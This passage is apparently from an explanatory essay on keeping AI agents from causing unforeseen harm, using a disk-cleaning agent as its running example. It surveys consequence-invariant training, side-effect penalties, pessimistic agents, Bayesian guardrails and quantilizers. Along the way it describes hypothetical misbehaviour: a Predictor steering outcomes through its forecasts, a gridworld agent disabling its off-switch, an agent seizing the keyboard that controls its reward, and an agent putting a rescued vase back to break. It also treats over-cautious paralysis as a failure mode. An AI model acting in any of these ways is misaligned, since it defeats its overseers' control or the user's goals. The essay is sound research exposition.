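The case for a small *C* is that nothing in the training signal depends on what happens after deployment. Developers can train the Predictor to forecast the effects of its own answers, but they must not reward it, or choose between versions of it, based on those effects. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariant training. Formally, if someone relabels future events without changing the past or any of the prior probabilities, training should treat the relabelled Predictors the same as the originals.

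They illustrate the idea with a number that starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. The chance that it moves up equals the Predictor's published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Any forecast in that range becomes accurate once published, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the Predictor should publish. A Predictor could steer the number towards 10 by publishing 75% whenever the number is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above.

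A consequence-invariant Predictor can't steer this way. Swapping up and down changes nothing in the past or the prior, so a Predictor that forecasts 75% at −5 must forecast 25% at 5, whereas the steering Predictor publishes 75% at both. The paper points out that the rule doesn't stop a Predictor from steering the number towards zero, because swapping up and down leaves zero unchanged.

Now suppose the developers score the Predictor on what happens after it publishes. If it always publishes 50%, its average squared error is 0.25. If it publishes 75%, the number moves up 75% of the time and the error falls to about 0.19. Training would therefore teach the Predictor to steer the number, even though the developers only wanted accurate forecasts.

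Reinforcement learning on outcomes breaks the symmetry more directly, because the developers choose which outcomes to reward. If they reward free disk space, relabelling the outcomes changes which agents training favours. Training can also make agents common that were very rare before it. A randomly initialised network almost never plays good chess, but training on wins and losses produces networks that do. In the same way, if a coordinated pattern of harmful behaviour raises the reward, training can make it common however small *R* was, because *C* can be enormous.

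Bengio and colleagues argue that training on human ratings already has this problem, because it rewards answers for their effect on the people who rate them. So their argument wouldn't cover a disk-space agent trained on human ratings. It might cover a separate Predictor that checked the agent's proposed deletions.

Even then, the bound doesn't cover some of the most ordinary ways of losing photographs, such as mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or people misusing an accurate Predictor. It also measures danger using the posterior, which may be wrong about the world. If nothing in the data suggests that an unreferenced folder might hold photographs, a perfectly trained Predictor could approve the deletion and still count as safe.

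Bengio and colleagues also assume that the prior and the data are neutral, meaning that nobody has chosen them to steer events. And they assume that a system relying on the exact posterior would itself stay below the limit on harm. The second assumption needs to be checked separately, because many approvals that each add a little risk could together add a lot.

### What each argument counts

The arguments reach different conclusions partly because they count different things:

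| Argument | What it counts | How it weights them | What it needs to assume about training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict counting argument | Goals that fit the training record | Equally | Training is about as likely to produce one as another |
| Turner and colleagues | Reassigned versions of a distribution over goals | Equally | Training tends to produce a typical version |
| Bengio and colleagues | Predictors with similar loss | By their probability at initialisation | Training doesn't favour dangerous ones much (*C* is small) |

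Belrose and Pope's objection applies to every row, since training doesn't sample evenly from any of these sets. But the third argument has the advantage that its weights come from a real process developers can run, whereas drawing a random goal requires first deciding how to list goals. It also makes explicit the gap between the count and the result of training, as the factor *C*. However, hardly any randomly initialised network has a low loss, so developers can't easily sample the bands that matter most.

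The arguments also rest on different assumptions about the system. Someone who counts goals assumes that the system will pursue one of them competently, whereas someone who counts Predictors treats coordinated behaviour as a coincidence unless training has selected for it. This difference is much like the earlier one between an agent that acts at random and a capable agent with a random goal.

Both counts could therefore be correct, and the disagreement is largely about which kind of system training produces. If a network came to pursue a hidden goal, that goal could cause all its underestimates of harm. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a network would still have to produce the same rare pattern of errors. But how rare the pattern is depends on how many settings of the weights produce a hidden goal, and the counting argument for schemers doesn't settle that either.

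### What an observer can infer from behaviour

Testing a system avoids the problem of choosing what to count, but it also has limits. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* works out how much an observer can infer about an agent's choices in a new setting from its behaviour in an old one. The paper makes the generous assumptions that the agent is competent, has learned exactly what its actions lead to in the old setting, and chooses whatever it believes is best.

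In the paper's example, an AI chooses between two treatments, and both the AI and the observer know how often each one works at each level of blood pressure. The AI then has to treat patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. In one causal model that fits all the data, the first treatment works for 80% of these patients and the second for 20%. In another model that fits equally well, the first works for 40% and the second for 80%. The observer doesn't know which model the AI has learned, so they can't predict which treatment it will choose.

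Across all the models that fit, the AI might believe the first treatment's success rate is anywhere from 40 percentage points lower than the second's to 80 points higher. If the AI knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, the range runs from 100 points lower to 100 points higher, so the observer learns nothing from the record. Watching the AI in more settings can narrow the range, but it widens if the AI pursues a proxy for the patients' health.

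The same problem arises for the harm that an agent expects to cause. Suppose that deleting a certain kind of folder leaves its owner satisfied half of the time, and so does keeping it. The agent may believe that the same owners would be satisfied either way, in which case it expects deletion to harm nobody. Or it may believe that deletion satisfies exactly the owners whom keeping the folder would disappoint, in which case it expects deletion to leave half of all owners worse off. Both beliefs fit the same record, so its expected harm could be anything from 0 to 0.5. (The general formula printed in the paper doesn't match its own definition of harm, since it gives a harm of 1 when both options always succeed. The two agree in this case.)

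A developer who wants the agent to give extra weight to harm, as in Richens and colleagues' λ rule, therefore can't tell from this record how much harm the agent estimates. The range of possible estimates is much narrower when deletion nearly always turns out well. If deletion leaves 99% of owners satisfied, and the agent's estimates reflect this, the estimated share of owners harmed can't exceed 1%. But this limit applies only to folders like those in the record.

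## Is doing nothing the safe default?

An agent that can't tell whether deleting a folder would do more harm than good also can't tell whether leaving it alone would be better. It needs some further reason to favour inaction, even if inaction seems more careful.

The strongest reason to treat inaction as the safe default is that it usually leaves more choices for later. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes a factory robot with a badly specified goal that breaks expensive equipment. Its designers can correct the goal immediately, but the equipment stays broken.

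Keeping a choice open is worth most when the agent may learn something before it has to choose. Suppose the mysterious folder has a 96% chance of being junk and a 4% chance of holding files the woman needs. Deleting it gains one unit if it is junk and loses 19 if she needs the files. Deleting it now has an expected value of 0.96 × 1 − 0.04 × 19 = 0.20, so an agent that considered only "delete now" and "never delete" would delete it.

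Suppose the agent can wait a week before deleting the folder, which lowers the gain from deleting junk to 0.9. If the woman needs the files, there is a 75% chance that she opens the folder during that week, in which case the agent keeps it. The chance of destroying files she needs falls from 4% to 1%, and the expected value rises to 0.96 × 0.9 − 0.01 × 19 = 0.67.

| Situation | Delete now | Wait a week, then decide |
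|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| The agent learns nothing during the week | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A backup cuts the loss from 19 units to 1 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

Waiting is worse than deleting at once if the week brings no information, if the woman can easily recover the files, or if the delay loses too much of the gain (more than about 60% in the first row). Waiting helps only because the agent decides at the end of the week. An agent that never deletes anything gets zero, which is less than the 0.20 from deleting the folder immediately.

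### When stopping does the damage

Inaction has unknown effects too. Some, like those of the delayed email, cancel out in expected value. But an agent in charge of a running process can also do predictable harm by stopping. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent driving a car along a winding road, where the car crashes if the agent does nothing. The disk-space agent could do milder harm by stopping halfway through moving the woman's photographs, leaving her albums split between two drives.

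A preference for leaving things alone may also be mere bias. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They describe a survey that asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Some of the customers already had much more reliable service than others. Of those with reliable service, 60% chose to keep it and 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of those with unreliable service, 58% chose to keep it and 6% chose the reliable service.

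Bostrom and Ord propose a test for this bias, which is to ask people who think that increasing some quantity would be bad whether decreasing it would be bad too. Those who say yes are claiming that the present level is better than the levels just above and below it. Few levels of any quantity have this property, so they should explain why the present one does.

Bostrom and Ord use human intelligence as an example. Many people think that raising it, even safely, would have bad consequences overall, and nearly all of them would also object to lowering it. Bostrom and Ord accept that some explanations for preferring the current level would pass the test. Intelligence may have already evolved to the best level, as the size of the heart relative to the body probably has. The cost of switching may exceed the benefit, as it might if the United States adopted the metric system. Or the possible losses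 may be much larger than the possible gains. But they point out that uncertainty alone doesn't favour the status quo, because the unexpected effects of a change could also be good.

The reversal test works well against someone who is confident that every change would be bad, but less well against an agent that can't tell. That agent can agree that a change in one direction would be an improvement and still not know which direction that is. Bostrom and Ord also say that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, since a wide range of levels is more likely to contain a best one than a narrow range.

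A second version of the test covers cases where switching has its own drawbacks. Suppose a poison in the water supply is about to damage everyone's brain slightly, and people take a permanent treatment that raises their intelligence just enough to compensate. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so everyone will become cleverer than before. Hardly anybody would add more poison to prevent this, which suggests that the higher level of intelligence would have been better from the start.

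Suppose an automatic clean-up program is about to delete the folder, and the agent can stop it with no downside. In the rare-loss case described earlier, where deletion loses one unit on average, the agent should stop the program for the same reason that it shouldn't delete the folder itself. An agent that would refuse to delete the folder but let the program do it either is biased towards whatever happens by default or believes that doing harm is worse than allowing it.

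### The paralysis argument

Many people believe that doing harm is worse than allowing it. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) argue in *The Paralysis Argument* that this belief, together with a similar one about harms and benefits, implies that people should do almost nothing.

"The Paralysis Argument" begins with a pair of enchanted dice. Anyone who rolls them gains a dollar. A total below the average saves a life, and any other total kills someone. On most theories that forbid doing harm, rolling the dice is wrong, because the chance of saving a life doesn't make up for the chance of killing someone. But driving to the supermarket is much the same, because it changes who is later conceived, and some of those people will cause fatal accidents while others will prevent them.

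The argument uses three claims about the strength of moral reasons:

- The reason against doing harm is stronger than the reason against allowing an equal harm.
- The reason against doing harm is stronger than the reason for providing an equal benefit.
- The reason for providing a benefit is no stronger than the reason for allowing one to happen.

Suppose that a harm counts double if the driver causes it, that benefits always count once, and that a thousand unforeseeable deaths and a thousand unforeseeable rescues will follow whether she drives or stays at home. If staying at home merely allows the deaths, it scores −1,000 + 1,000 = 0. Driving causes them, so it scores −2,000 + 1,000 = −1,000, and the benefit of a shopping trip is too small to make up the difference. The harm-averse agent of Richens and colleagues has a similar problem if its default is inaction.

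MacAskill and Mogensen think that the conclusion that people should do nothing is absurd, and that anyone who accepts the usual rules against doing harm therefore has to give something up. They consider several ways to avoid that conclusion.

Lenman would say that unforeseeable effects don't matter morally. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that "unforeseeable" can't just mean "below some fixed probability". Suppose the chance that pressing a button will kill someone is just low enough to ignore. Anyone about to press it should reconsider if they learn that it has the same chance of killing a million people.

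Another reply is that the driver isn't responsible for harm that other people freely go on to do. But selling weapons to a murderous dictator seems wrong even if he would otherwise buy them elsewhere, and that harm also results from someone else's choices.

One could also object that sitting still doesn't always merely allow things to happen. If an earthquake throws a man on top of a woman who can't breathe under his weight, he kills her by staying where he is. MacAskill and Mogensen admit that, because of this, they are not fully confident that their argument favours immobility. They think such cases are unusual, and that if the argument doesn't require people to sit still, it probably requires something almost as unappealing, such as following every impulse and never making a plan.

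Perhaps the most promising reply is that driving doesn't make any particular person worse off in expectation. It is as likely to prevent a given stranger's early death as to cause it, so nobody has grounds to complain. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with an ambulance that automatically runs over a pedestrian whenever this would save more patients on board. They think it would be wrong for a town to buy this ambulance, even though buying it might improve everyone's chances of survival. But the town knows exactly how the ambulance would kill people, whereas the driver has no idea how her trip might kill anyone, so the example is weaker evidence about unforeseeable harms than about foreseeable ones.

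The forum essay *deontology the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* explains the asymmetry between harms and benefits as a ratio. On this view, killing one person to save three is wrong because the benefit is too small compared with the harm, but killing one to save billions is permissible. This alone doesn't help the driver, because her unforeseeable harms and benefits are about equal. MacAskill and Mogensen themselves propose improving the ratio by acting to benefit the very long-term future, for instance by working to prevent human extinction. They concede that this is extremely demanding, since it permits little else.

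An AI developer can avoid this problem more easily by having the agent give extra weight only to harms that there is some reason to think are more likely if it acts. These include the loss of the photographs but not a traffic death in the next century. The agent then remains cautious about deleting folders but can still send an email.

### Turning the default into a penalty

AI researchers met a more practical version of the question. A designer can't list everything that an agent should avoid breaking. So researchers tried making the agent pay for changing its surroundings, with a default state of the world as the point of comparison. In the general form that Krakovna and colleagues describe, the agent's reward at each step is

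task reward − β × (distance between the present state and the baseline state),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The agent can still break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty. But it shouldn't break a vase just to save a few steps. The baseline can be any of three states, and each creates a bad incentive.

| Baseline state | What the agent compares the present with | Bad incentive |
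|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was when the agent began | Prevent changes that other people make |
| Inaction from the start | The world as it would be if the agent had never acted | Undo its own good work |
| Inaction at each step | The world as it would be if the agent had skipped its latest action | Ignore some harms that arrive later |

Krakovna and colleagues show the first two problems in gridworlds, which are small simulated rooms divided into squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. An agent that compares the room with its starting state may take the sushi off the belt, because once the customer eats it, the room can never return to that state.

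In another room, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward for rescuing the vase. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the vase is broken in the baseline, so the agent keeps receiving a penalty for as long as the vase is intact. It therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt.

Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step prevents this, because the agent is penalized for the rescue only once. But an agent that drops a vase from a tall building gets no penalty, because the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, it would break whether or not the agent did anything. Researchers can reduce this problem by simulating what would happen later if the agent did nothing more.

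That solution also has a gap. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens a door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulation penalises the agent for opening the door, but once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door.

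### Three ways to measure a change

The distance from the baseline also needs a definition. A simple one is how hard it would be to return to the baseline state, but this makes breaking one vase as bad as breaking a hundred, since the baseline state can't be restored in either case.

The relative reachability penalty, from the 2018 paper, measures how much harder each possible state of the world has become to reach compared with the baseline, averaged over all states. States that have become easier to reach count as zero.

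Suppose a folder can be on the disk, on an external drive or permanently deleted. If the agent does nothing, it can still reach all three states. If it permanently deletes the folder, it can reach only one, so the penalty is 2/3. If it moves the folder to the external drive, it can still reach all three, so the penalty is zero when distance doesn't matter.

In the gridworld test, the agent had to push a box out of its way. A short route left the box stuck in a corner, and a slightly longer one left it where the agent could still move it. The agent could not return to the starting state after taking either route. Agents with the simple penalty took the short route, while agents with relative reachability took the longer one.

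The average can still understate repeated damage. With several folders of this kind, each permanent deletion cuts the number of reachable states to a third. The first deletion adds 0.67 to the penalty, but the sixth adds less than 0.003 because nearly all the original states are already unreachable. The penalty therefore gives an agent that has deleted five folders hardly any reason to spare the next.

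Attainable utility preservation, the method in *Conservative Agency*, uses a set of extra goals instead of states. For each goal, the agent estimates how well it could do after the action and how well after doing nothing. It adds up the absolute differences, divides by the total it could achieve after doing nothing, multiplies by a weight λ, and subtracts the result from its task reward.

For example, one extra goal might be to edit a file in the folder, and another to install a large program. Suppose the agent could score 10 and 5 on them after doing nothing, but 0 and 10 after deleting the folder. The differences, 10 and 5, add up to 15, which is also the total score after doing nothing. With λ at 0.67, the penalty is therefore 0.67, and a third of it is for making the program easier to install.

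Turner and colleagues penalise improvements as well as losses because an agent that expected people to switch it off could otherwise disable the switch without penalty, since this would only increase what it could achieve. But their basic version failed to prevent this. The agent could wait one step and still disable the switch on the next, so disabling it immediately looked only slightly different from doing nothing. With their settings the penalty was 1, but it would have been 250 if disabling the switch had been compared with being switched off.

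Turner and colleagues generated the extra goals at random, without trying to match what people want. In one gridworld, five of these goals were enough to stop the agent from causing the side effect. This suggests that an action that damages the agent's ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will often also damage its ability to pursue the right one.

The future-tasks method, from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, rewards the agent for remaining able to do other tasks afterwards. Each possible task is to reach some state, and is worth γ^*n*, where γ is slightly below 1 and *n* is the number of steps needed to reach that state. The extra reward is proportional to the average value of all the possible tasks.

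This alone would encourage the agent to take the sushi, since some future tasks might need it. The method therefore adds a hypothetical second agent that did nothing during the first task, and sets *n* to the larger of the two agents' step counts. If γ is 0.99 and the idle agent needs 20 steps, the task is worth 0.82 whether the real agent needs 10 steps or 20, but 0.74 if it needs 30. If the customer would have eaten the sushi, so that the idle agent could never do the task, the real agent gains nothing by saving it.

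The results below are average incidents per run. In the last test, the agent had to collect two coins without getting two boxes stuck.

| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase broken | One box stuck | Two boxes stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no idle agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, with idle agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

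With three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory, and an agent using a neural network to approximate it caused about one side effect per run, compared with three for an agent with no extra reward. The method also compares the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing from the start. This gives the agent a reason to close the door on its way to the shop, but it can bring back the incentive to put the rescued vase back on the belt.

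### Where the idea has gone since

These experiments are several years old, and their agents were tiny programs that learned by trial and error. Some later work keeps the basic design. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still compares each action with doing nothing at that step, but penalises only changes for the worse. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses attainable utility in a design for agents that let people correct them, and extends it to situations that the agent can only partly observe. In that design, doing nothing is only a point of comparison, and the agent chooses between acting, waiting for a person's response, and switching itself off.

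*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty to agents built on language models. Several overseers, which can be smaller models, score each proposed action and a cautious alternative, and the penalty is the total difference between the scores. The penalty's weight, λ, rises after a bad outcome and falls after a good one. If the target is one bad outcome in 20, each bad outcome raises λ 19 times as much as each good one lowers it.

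Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of bad outcomes will not exceed the target, but they assume that enough caution prevents harm. With a large enough λ, the agent takes the cautious alternative. If that alternative is to let go of the steering wheel, raising λ makes things worse. The proof also requires the agent to observe the harm. If the woman doesn't notice that her photographs are gone until next year, λ will fall after the deletion because the agent has observed no harm.

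Tools for current agents often use a simpler idea. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes labels that mark a tool as read-only or destructive, and a guard that blocks actions that are hard to reverse. Both address the risk of irreversible harm without trying to measure every change.

### A change is not a harm

A side-effect penalty can help when an agent's model includes a consequence but not how good or bad it is. If the model includes the contents of the folder, the penalty discourages the agent from destroying them, even if the agent has no information about whether anybody wants them. But if the model includes only disk space and links between programs, losing the photographs changes nothing that the penalty measures.

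The penalty also doesn't depend on whether a change is good or bad. Permanently deleting the only copy of the photographs can remove as many reachable states as permanently deleting a corrupted cache of the same size. Relative reachability then gives both deletions a penalty of 2/3, even though losing the photographs is a disaster and deleting the cache is a repair. Leaving the cache to crash the woman's editor every day incurs no penalty under either inaction baseline.

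Another problem is that the attainable utility and future tasks penalties both protect the agent's own options, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out. If the agent has no permission to open the woman's diary, deleting it may barely affect what the agent can do later, even though she loses a great deal.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others and learning the weights from human feedback. This would bring the penalty closer to an estimate of harm. But the agent would then need to know which states people value, and the penalty was attractive because it seemed to work without that knowledge.

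## How can an agent limit harm that its model may be missing?

A side-effect penalty discourages every large change, even one the agent understands well. Other decision rules make an agent careful mainly where it is unsure. They differ in how much weight the agent gives to an unlikely theory that predicts serious harm, and in what happens if it has no theory that predicts such harm.

Suppose the disk-space agent has three theories about the mysterious folder. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a harmless deletion gains one unit and a harmful one loses nine.

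| Theory about the folder | Weight | Probability that deletion does harm | Expected value of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left over from an uninstalled program | 0.6 | 1% | 0.9 |
| Old cache | 0.3 | 2% | 0.8 |
| Somebody's personal files | 0.1 | 50% | −4 |

Averaged over the theories, deleting the folder has a 6.2% probability of harm and an expected value of 0.38. An agent that maximises expected value therefore deletes it, which is a bad mistake if the third theory is right.

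### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with many world-models, each of which predicts what the agent will observe and how much reward it will get if it acts in a given way. The agent keeps the most probable models, adding them in order until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level, β. It judges each plan by its expected reward under the least favourable of these models, rather than by an average across models, and follows the plan with the highest worst-case reward.

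If β is 0.8, the disk-space agent keeps the first two theories. The worst case for deleting the folder is then a gain of 0.8, so the agent deletes it. If β is 0.95, the agent keeps all three theories and the worst case is a loss of 4, so it leaves the folder alone.

An agent this cautious would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who can choose an action on its behalf. At each step, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor's behaviour at random, according to how probable it thinks they are. It calculates how much reward the mentor would get, and it defers if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. Suppose the mentor is the woman, who always opens a folder before deciding, at a cost of 0.1. Under the first theory, her expected value is 0.89. The agent with β at 0.95 expects nothing from leaving the folder alone, so it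 has a good chance of asking her. (In the paper, rewards run from 0 to 1, and the agent also defers whenever the worst case for every plan is 0.)

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that its chance of deferring to the mentor falls towards zero. The agent can also do better than imitate the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and one that earns 1/2, the agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

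Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Take any event *E*, such as the permanent deletion of a folder that nobody has opened. The probability that the agent is never the first to cause *E* is at least

1 − (1 − β)/*w*,

where *w* is the starting probability of one particular world-model. That model matches the real world exactly until *E* happens, and then predicts a reward of zero forever. Until *E* happens, no observation can count against this model any more than it counts against the truth. If β is high enough, the agent probably always keeps the model, so any plan that would immediately cause *E* has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then prefers another plan or defers to the mentor.

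The guarantee holds even if nobody tells the agent that *E* is bad or describes *E* to it. But the agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. If *w* is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 0.99999999. More complicated events tend to have a lower *w*, so they need a β even closer to 1.

The theorem also applies to unprecedented events that are good. An agent that has never seen anyone repair a corrupted cache will hesitate to be the first, just as it hesitates to delete an unopened folder. Nearly everything an agent does is also unprecedented if described in enough detail, such as "deleting a 41-gigabyte folder on a Tuesday". An agent pessimistic enough to avoid every such event would have to leave all its decisions to the mentor.

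Cohen raises this worry himself in a forum post with the same title, writing that it isn't clear how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident it was safe (michaelcohen, 2020). The agent also needs far too much computation to run on a real computer, and the guarantees about its reward apply only in the long run.

The post gives an informal reason to think that even much less pessimism would be enough to prevent some disasters. Suppose one model predicts that rewards depend on how satisfied the agent's operators are, and another predicts that they depend on which keys somebody presses on a certain keyboard. An agent that believed the second model might seize the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models expects that seizing it would displease the operators and so might earn very little. Likewise, an agent unsure whether its reward tracks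 free space or the woman's satisfaction would avoid actions that do badly on either.

The theorem doesn't help if none of the agent's hypotheses includes the harm. Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids this problem by considering every world-model within a large computational limit, including models in which some harmless-looking act causes disaster for no reason. A practical agent considers far fewer models. If the disk-space agent had no hypothesis involving personal files, its worst case would be a 2% chance of harm, and no value of β would stop it from deleting the folder.

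A program must also be able to detect the event from the agent's record of actions, observations and rewards. For example, it could detect that the agent deleted a folder without opening it, but not that the folder held photographs if nothing in the record shows what was inside.

### Letting the most cautious plausible theory decide

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply a similar idea to a guardrail, a separate check that blocks an action if its estimated probability of harm is above some limit. (The Predictor described earlier is a later proposal for producing such estimates.)

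An agent's theories are like a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if the person who is right is in the minority. Acting on the highest estimate of harm is safe, but it lets one member with a far-fetched theory block every action. So a guardrail that blocks harmful actions should consider how plausible each theory is.

Their first rule multiplies each theory's weight by the probability of harm it predicts, picks the theory with the highest product, and uses that theory's prediction. For the folder, the products are 0.006, 0.006 and 0.05, so the guardrail uses the third theory's prediction of 50%. Bengio and colleagues prove that after enough observations, the true probability of harm will be no higher than this estimate. The proof assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and that the true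 theory is on the list with a starting probability above zero. Under these assumptions, the evidence eventually singles out the true theory. The proof doesn't specify how many observations are enough.

An agent's own actions affect what it observes, so its observations are rarely independent in this way, and the second rule doesn't assume they are. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and all the theories ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest probability of harm that any of the kept theories predicts.

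For the folder, the fraction is 1 for the first theory, 0.3/0.9 (or 1/3) for the second, and 0.1 for the third. Suppose the guardrail blocks any action with more than a 5% chance of harm.

| Estimate | Probability of harm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 6.2% | Block |
| Highest, α above 1/3 (first theory only) | 1% | Allow |
| Highest, α above 0.1 and up to 1/3 (first two) | 2% | Allow |
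| Highest, α of 0.1 or less (all three) | 50% | Block |

The verdict depends on the cut-off. A worst-case rule that covers only the first two theories can even be less cautious than an average, because the average always includes the third.

The theorem supports only the cautious settings. If α is less than δ times the true theory's starting probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the second rule's estimate never falls below the true probability of harm. For example, if the true theory started at 10% and the designers accept a 5% chance that the estimate is ever too low, α must be below 0.005. Excluding the third theory requires an α above 0.1, and the theorem can't give even a 90% guarantee at that setting, whatever the true theory's starting probability. The designers also don't know the true theory's starting probability, because they don't know which theory is true.

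Bengio and colleagues tested both rules on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. Each lever had ten yes-or-no features, and its average reward was the number of those features that also appeared on a hidden list. The agent began by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely. It sought reward, but if any single reward was too high, the machine exploded and the run ended. The researchers simulated 10,000 runs of up to 25 pulls for each guardrail.

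With α close to 0, the second rule blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rarely blocked anything, and the agent often died. With α in between, it performed sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than a guardrail that used the ordinary average. The first rule was about as restrictive as the second with a low α.

Even a guardrail with access to the hidden list allowed many deaths when its limit was a 10% chance of harm per pull. If every pull carried a 10% risk, 93% of 25-pull runs would end in an explosion. An agent that takes many actions therefore needs a much stricter limit for each one.

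The experiment gives little reason to prefer these rules to the average. When α was high, the second rule usually underestimated the danger of actions with a 50% chance of harm, which are the most important ones to catch. The test was also easier than it could have been, because the hidden list was always among the theories the agent considered.

When the true theory is missing, the evidence favours whichever available theories best predict the observations. For the disk-space agent, these may be theories that predict free space perfectly but leave out photographs. More data would then make the agent more confident without improving its estimate of harm.

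Bengio and colleagues also consider two theories that are identical except that one is about whether harm has occurred and the other about whether somebody has recorded it. Both predict the same data until the recording fails. A small enough α probably keeps both on the list, so an agent that has heard no complaints could still allow for the possibility that the woman hasn't yet noticed her loss, but only if it has already thought of that possibility.

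### What a cut-off ignores

Planning for the worst case among the most probable theories has a precise justification. In *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, Simeone (2026) considers an agent that knows the probability of every state of the world and wants the highest value it can count on with, say, 90% probability. He proves that the agent loses nothing by choosing a suitable set of states with a total probability of at least 90% and planning for the worst state in that set.

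The same result shows a weakness in this rule, which takes no account of how bad the remaining 10% of cases are. If the agent applied the rule to the three theories about the folder, it could count, with 90% probability, on a gain of 0.8 from deletion. That figure would stay the same even if a harmful deletion under the third theory lost nine million units instead of nine.

The agent's decision can also depend on how it divides the same information into theories. In the rare-loss example from the beginning, deleting the folder gains one unit 95% of the time and loses 39 otherwise. If Cohen and Hutter's agent has a single theory, "5% of folders like this hold photographs", its worst case is that theory's average, a loss of one unit, so it leaves the folder alone whatever the value of β. If it instead has two theories, "this folder is junk" at 95% and "this folder holds photographs" at 5%,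 then with β at 0.9 it keeps only the first and deletes the folder.

Ignorance priors had the same problem with lists of possibilities. Setting β high enough that the agent keeps both theories partly solves it here. But the agent then plans as if a loss of 39 were certain, which makes it much more cautious than the 5% chance justifies.

### Reading a goal as a clue

The rules so far deal with uncertainty about an action's effects, but the agent can also be unsure how much those effects matter. Inverse reward design treats the goal that designers write down as evidence of what they want, not as a complete statement of it.

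Suppose the designers told the agent to free as much space as possible, and had in mind test computers that held only caches and old downloads. A designer who cared about photographs would have written the same goal as one who didn't, because those computers had no photographs to lose. The stated goal is therefore good evidence about how to treat caches but none about how to treat photographs. Inverse reward design formalizes this reasoning with Bayes' rule. For each possible true goal, the agent estimates how likely the designers would have been to write the stated goal, given the situations they had in mind.

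Suppose this leaves the agent thinking that losing a folder of photographs is equally likely to be worth −20, 0 or +20 to the woman. The average is zero, so an agent that maximises expected value still deletes the folder to gain one unit of space. Rohin Shah makes this point in a comment on michaelcohen's post, using the example of a lava tile that an agent has never encountered. The method makes the agent unsure about the lava, but the expected reward for stepping on it is still zero. To avoid the lava, the agent also needs a risk-averse planning rule. An agent that planned for the worst case would keep the photographs, because deleting them could lead to a net loss of 19 units.

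A better prior would also protect the photographs. On a computer already arranged to suit the woman, unfamiliar contents are more likely to be valuable than a nuisance. If the agent assigns probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% to the values −20, 0 and +20, the average is −10, so even an agent with no special aversion to risk would leave the photographs alone.

Either way, the agent must be able to tell photographs from other files. If its model describes folders only by their size and links to programs, a folder of photographs looks like any other folder without links. The agent then sees no unfamiliar feature, so inverse reward design gives it no reason for caution.

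### Staying close to what trusted people do

A quantilizer chooses actions without a theory of harm. It starts from a trusted distribution, such as a record of how often careful technicians take each action in a given situation. It ranks the actions by its own estimate of their value, takes the top fraction *q* of the distribution, and picks at random from that fraction.

If *q* is 10%, every action in the top part becomes ten times as likely, and every action outside it becomes impossible. An action on the boundary falls in between. So if the trusted distribution has an expected harm of *c*, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most *c*/*q*. This holds for any measure of harm that is never negative, including one nobody has thought of.

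Take the earlier choice between doing nothing (50%), clearing caches (49.99%) and wiping the woman's home folder (0.01%), which were worth 0, 1 and −20 to her. The agent's score ranked wiping first. A quantilizer with the same options does this:

| Top fraction *q* | Chance of wiping the folder | Average value to the woman |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.02% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.98 |
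| 1% | 1% | 0.79 |
| 0.1% | 10% | −1.1 |
| 0.01% | 100% | −20 |

A moderate *q* gets nearly all of the benefit. The exponential rule from that example never did better than about 0.62 because it gave extra weight to extreme scores, whereas a quantilizer uses only their ranking. But when *q* is as small as the most dangerous action's probability, the quantilizer maximises the score.

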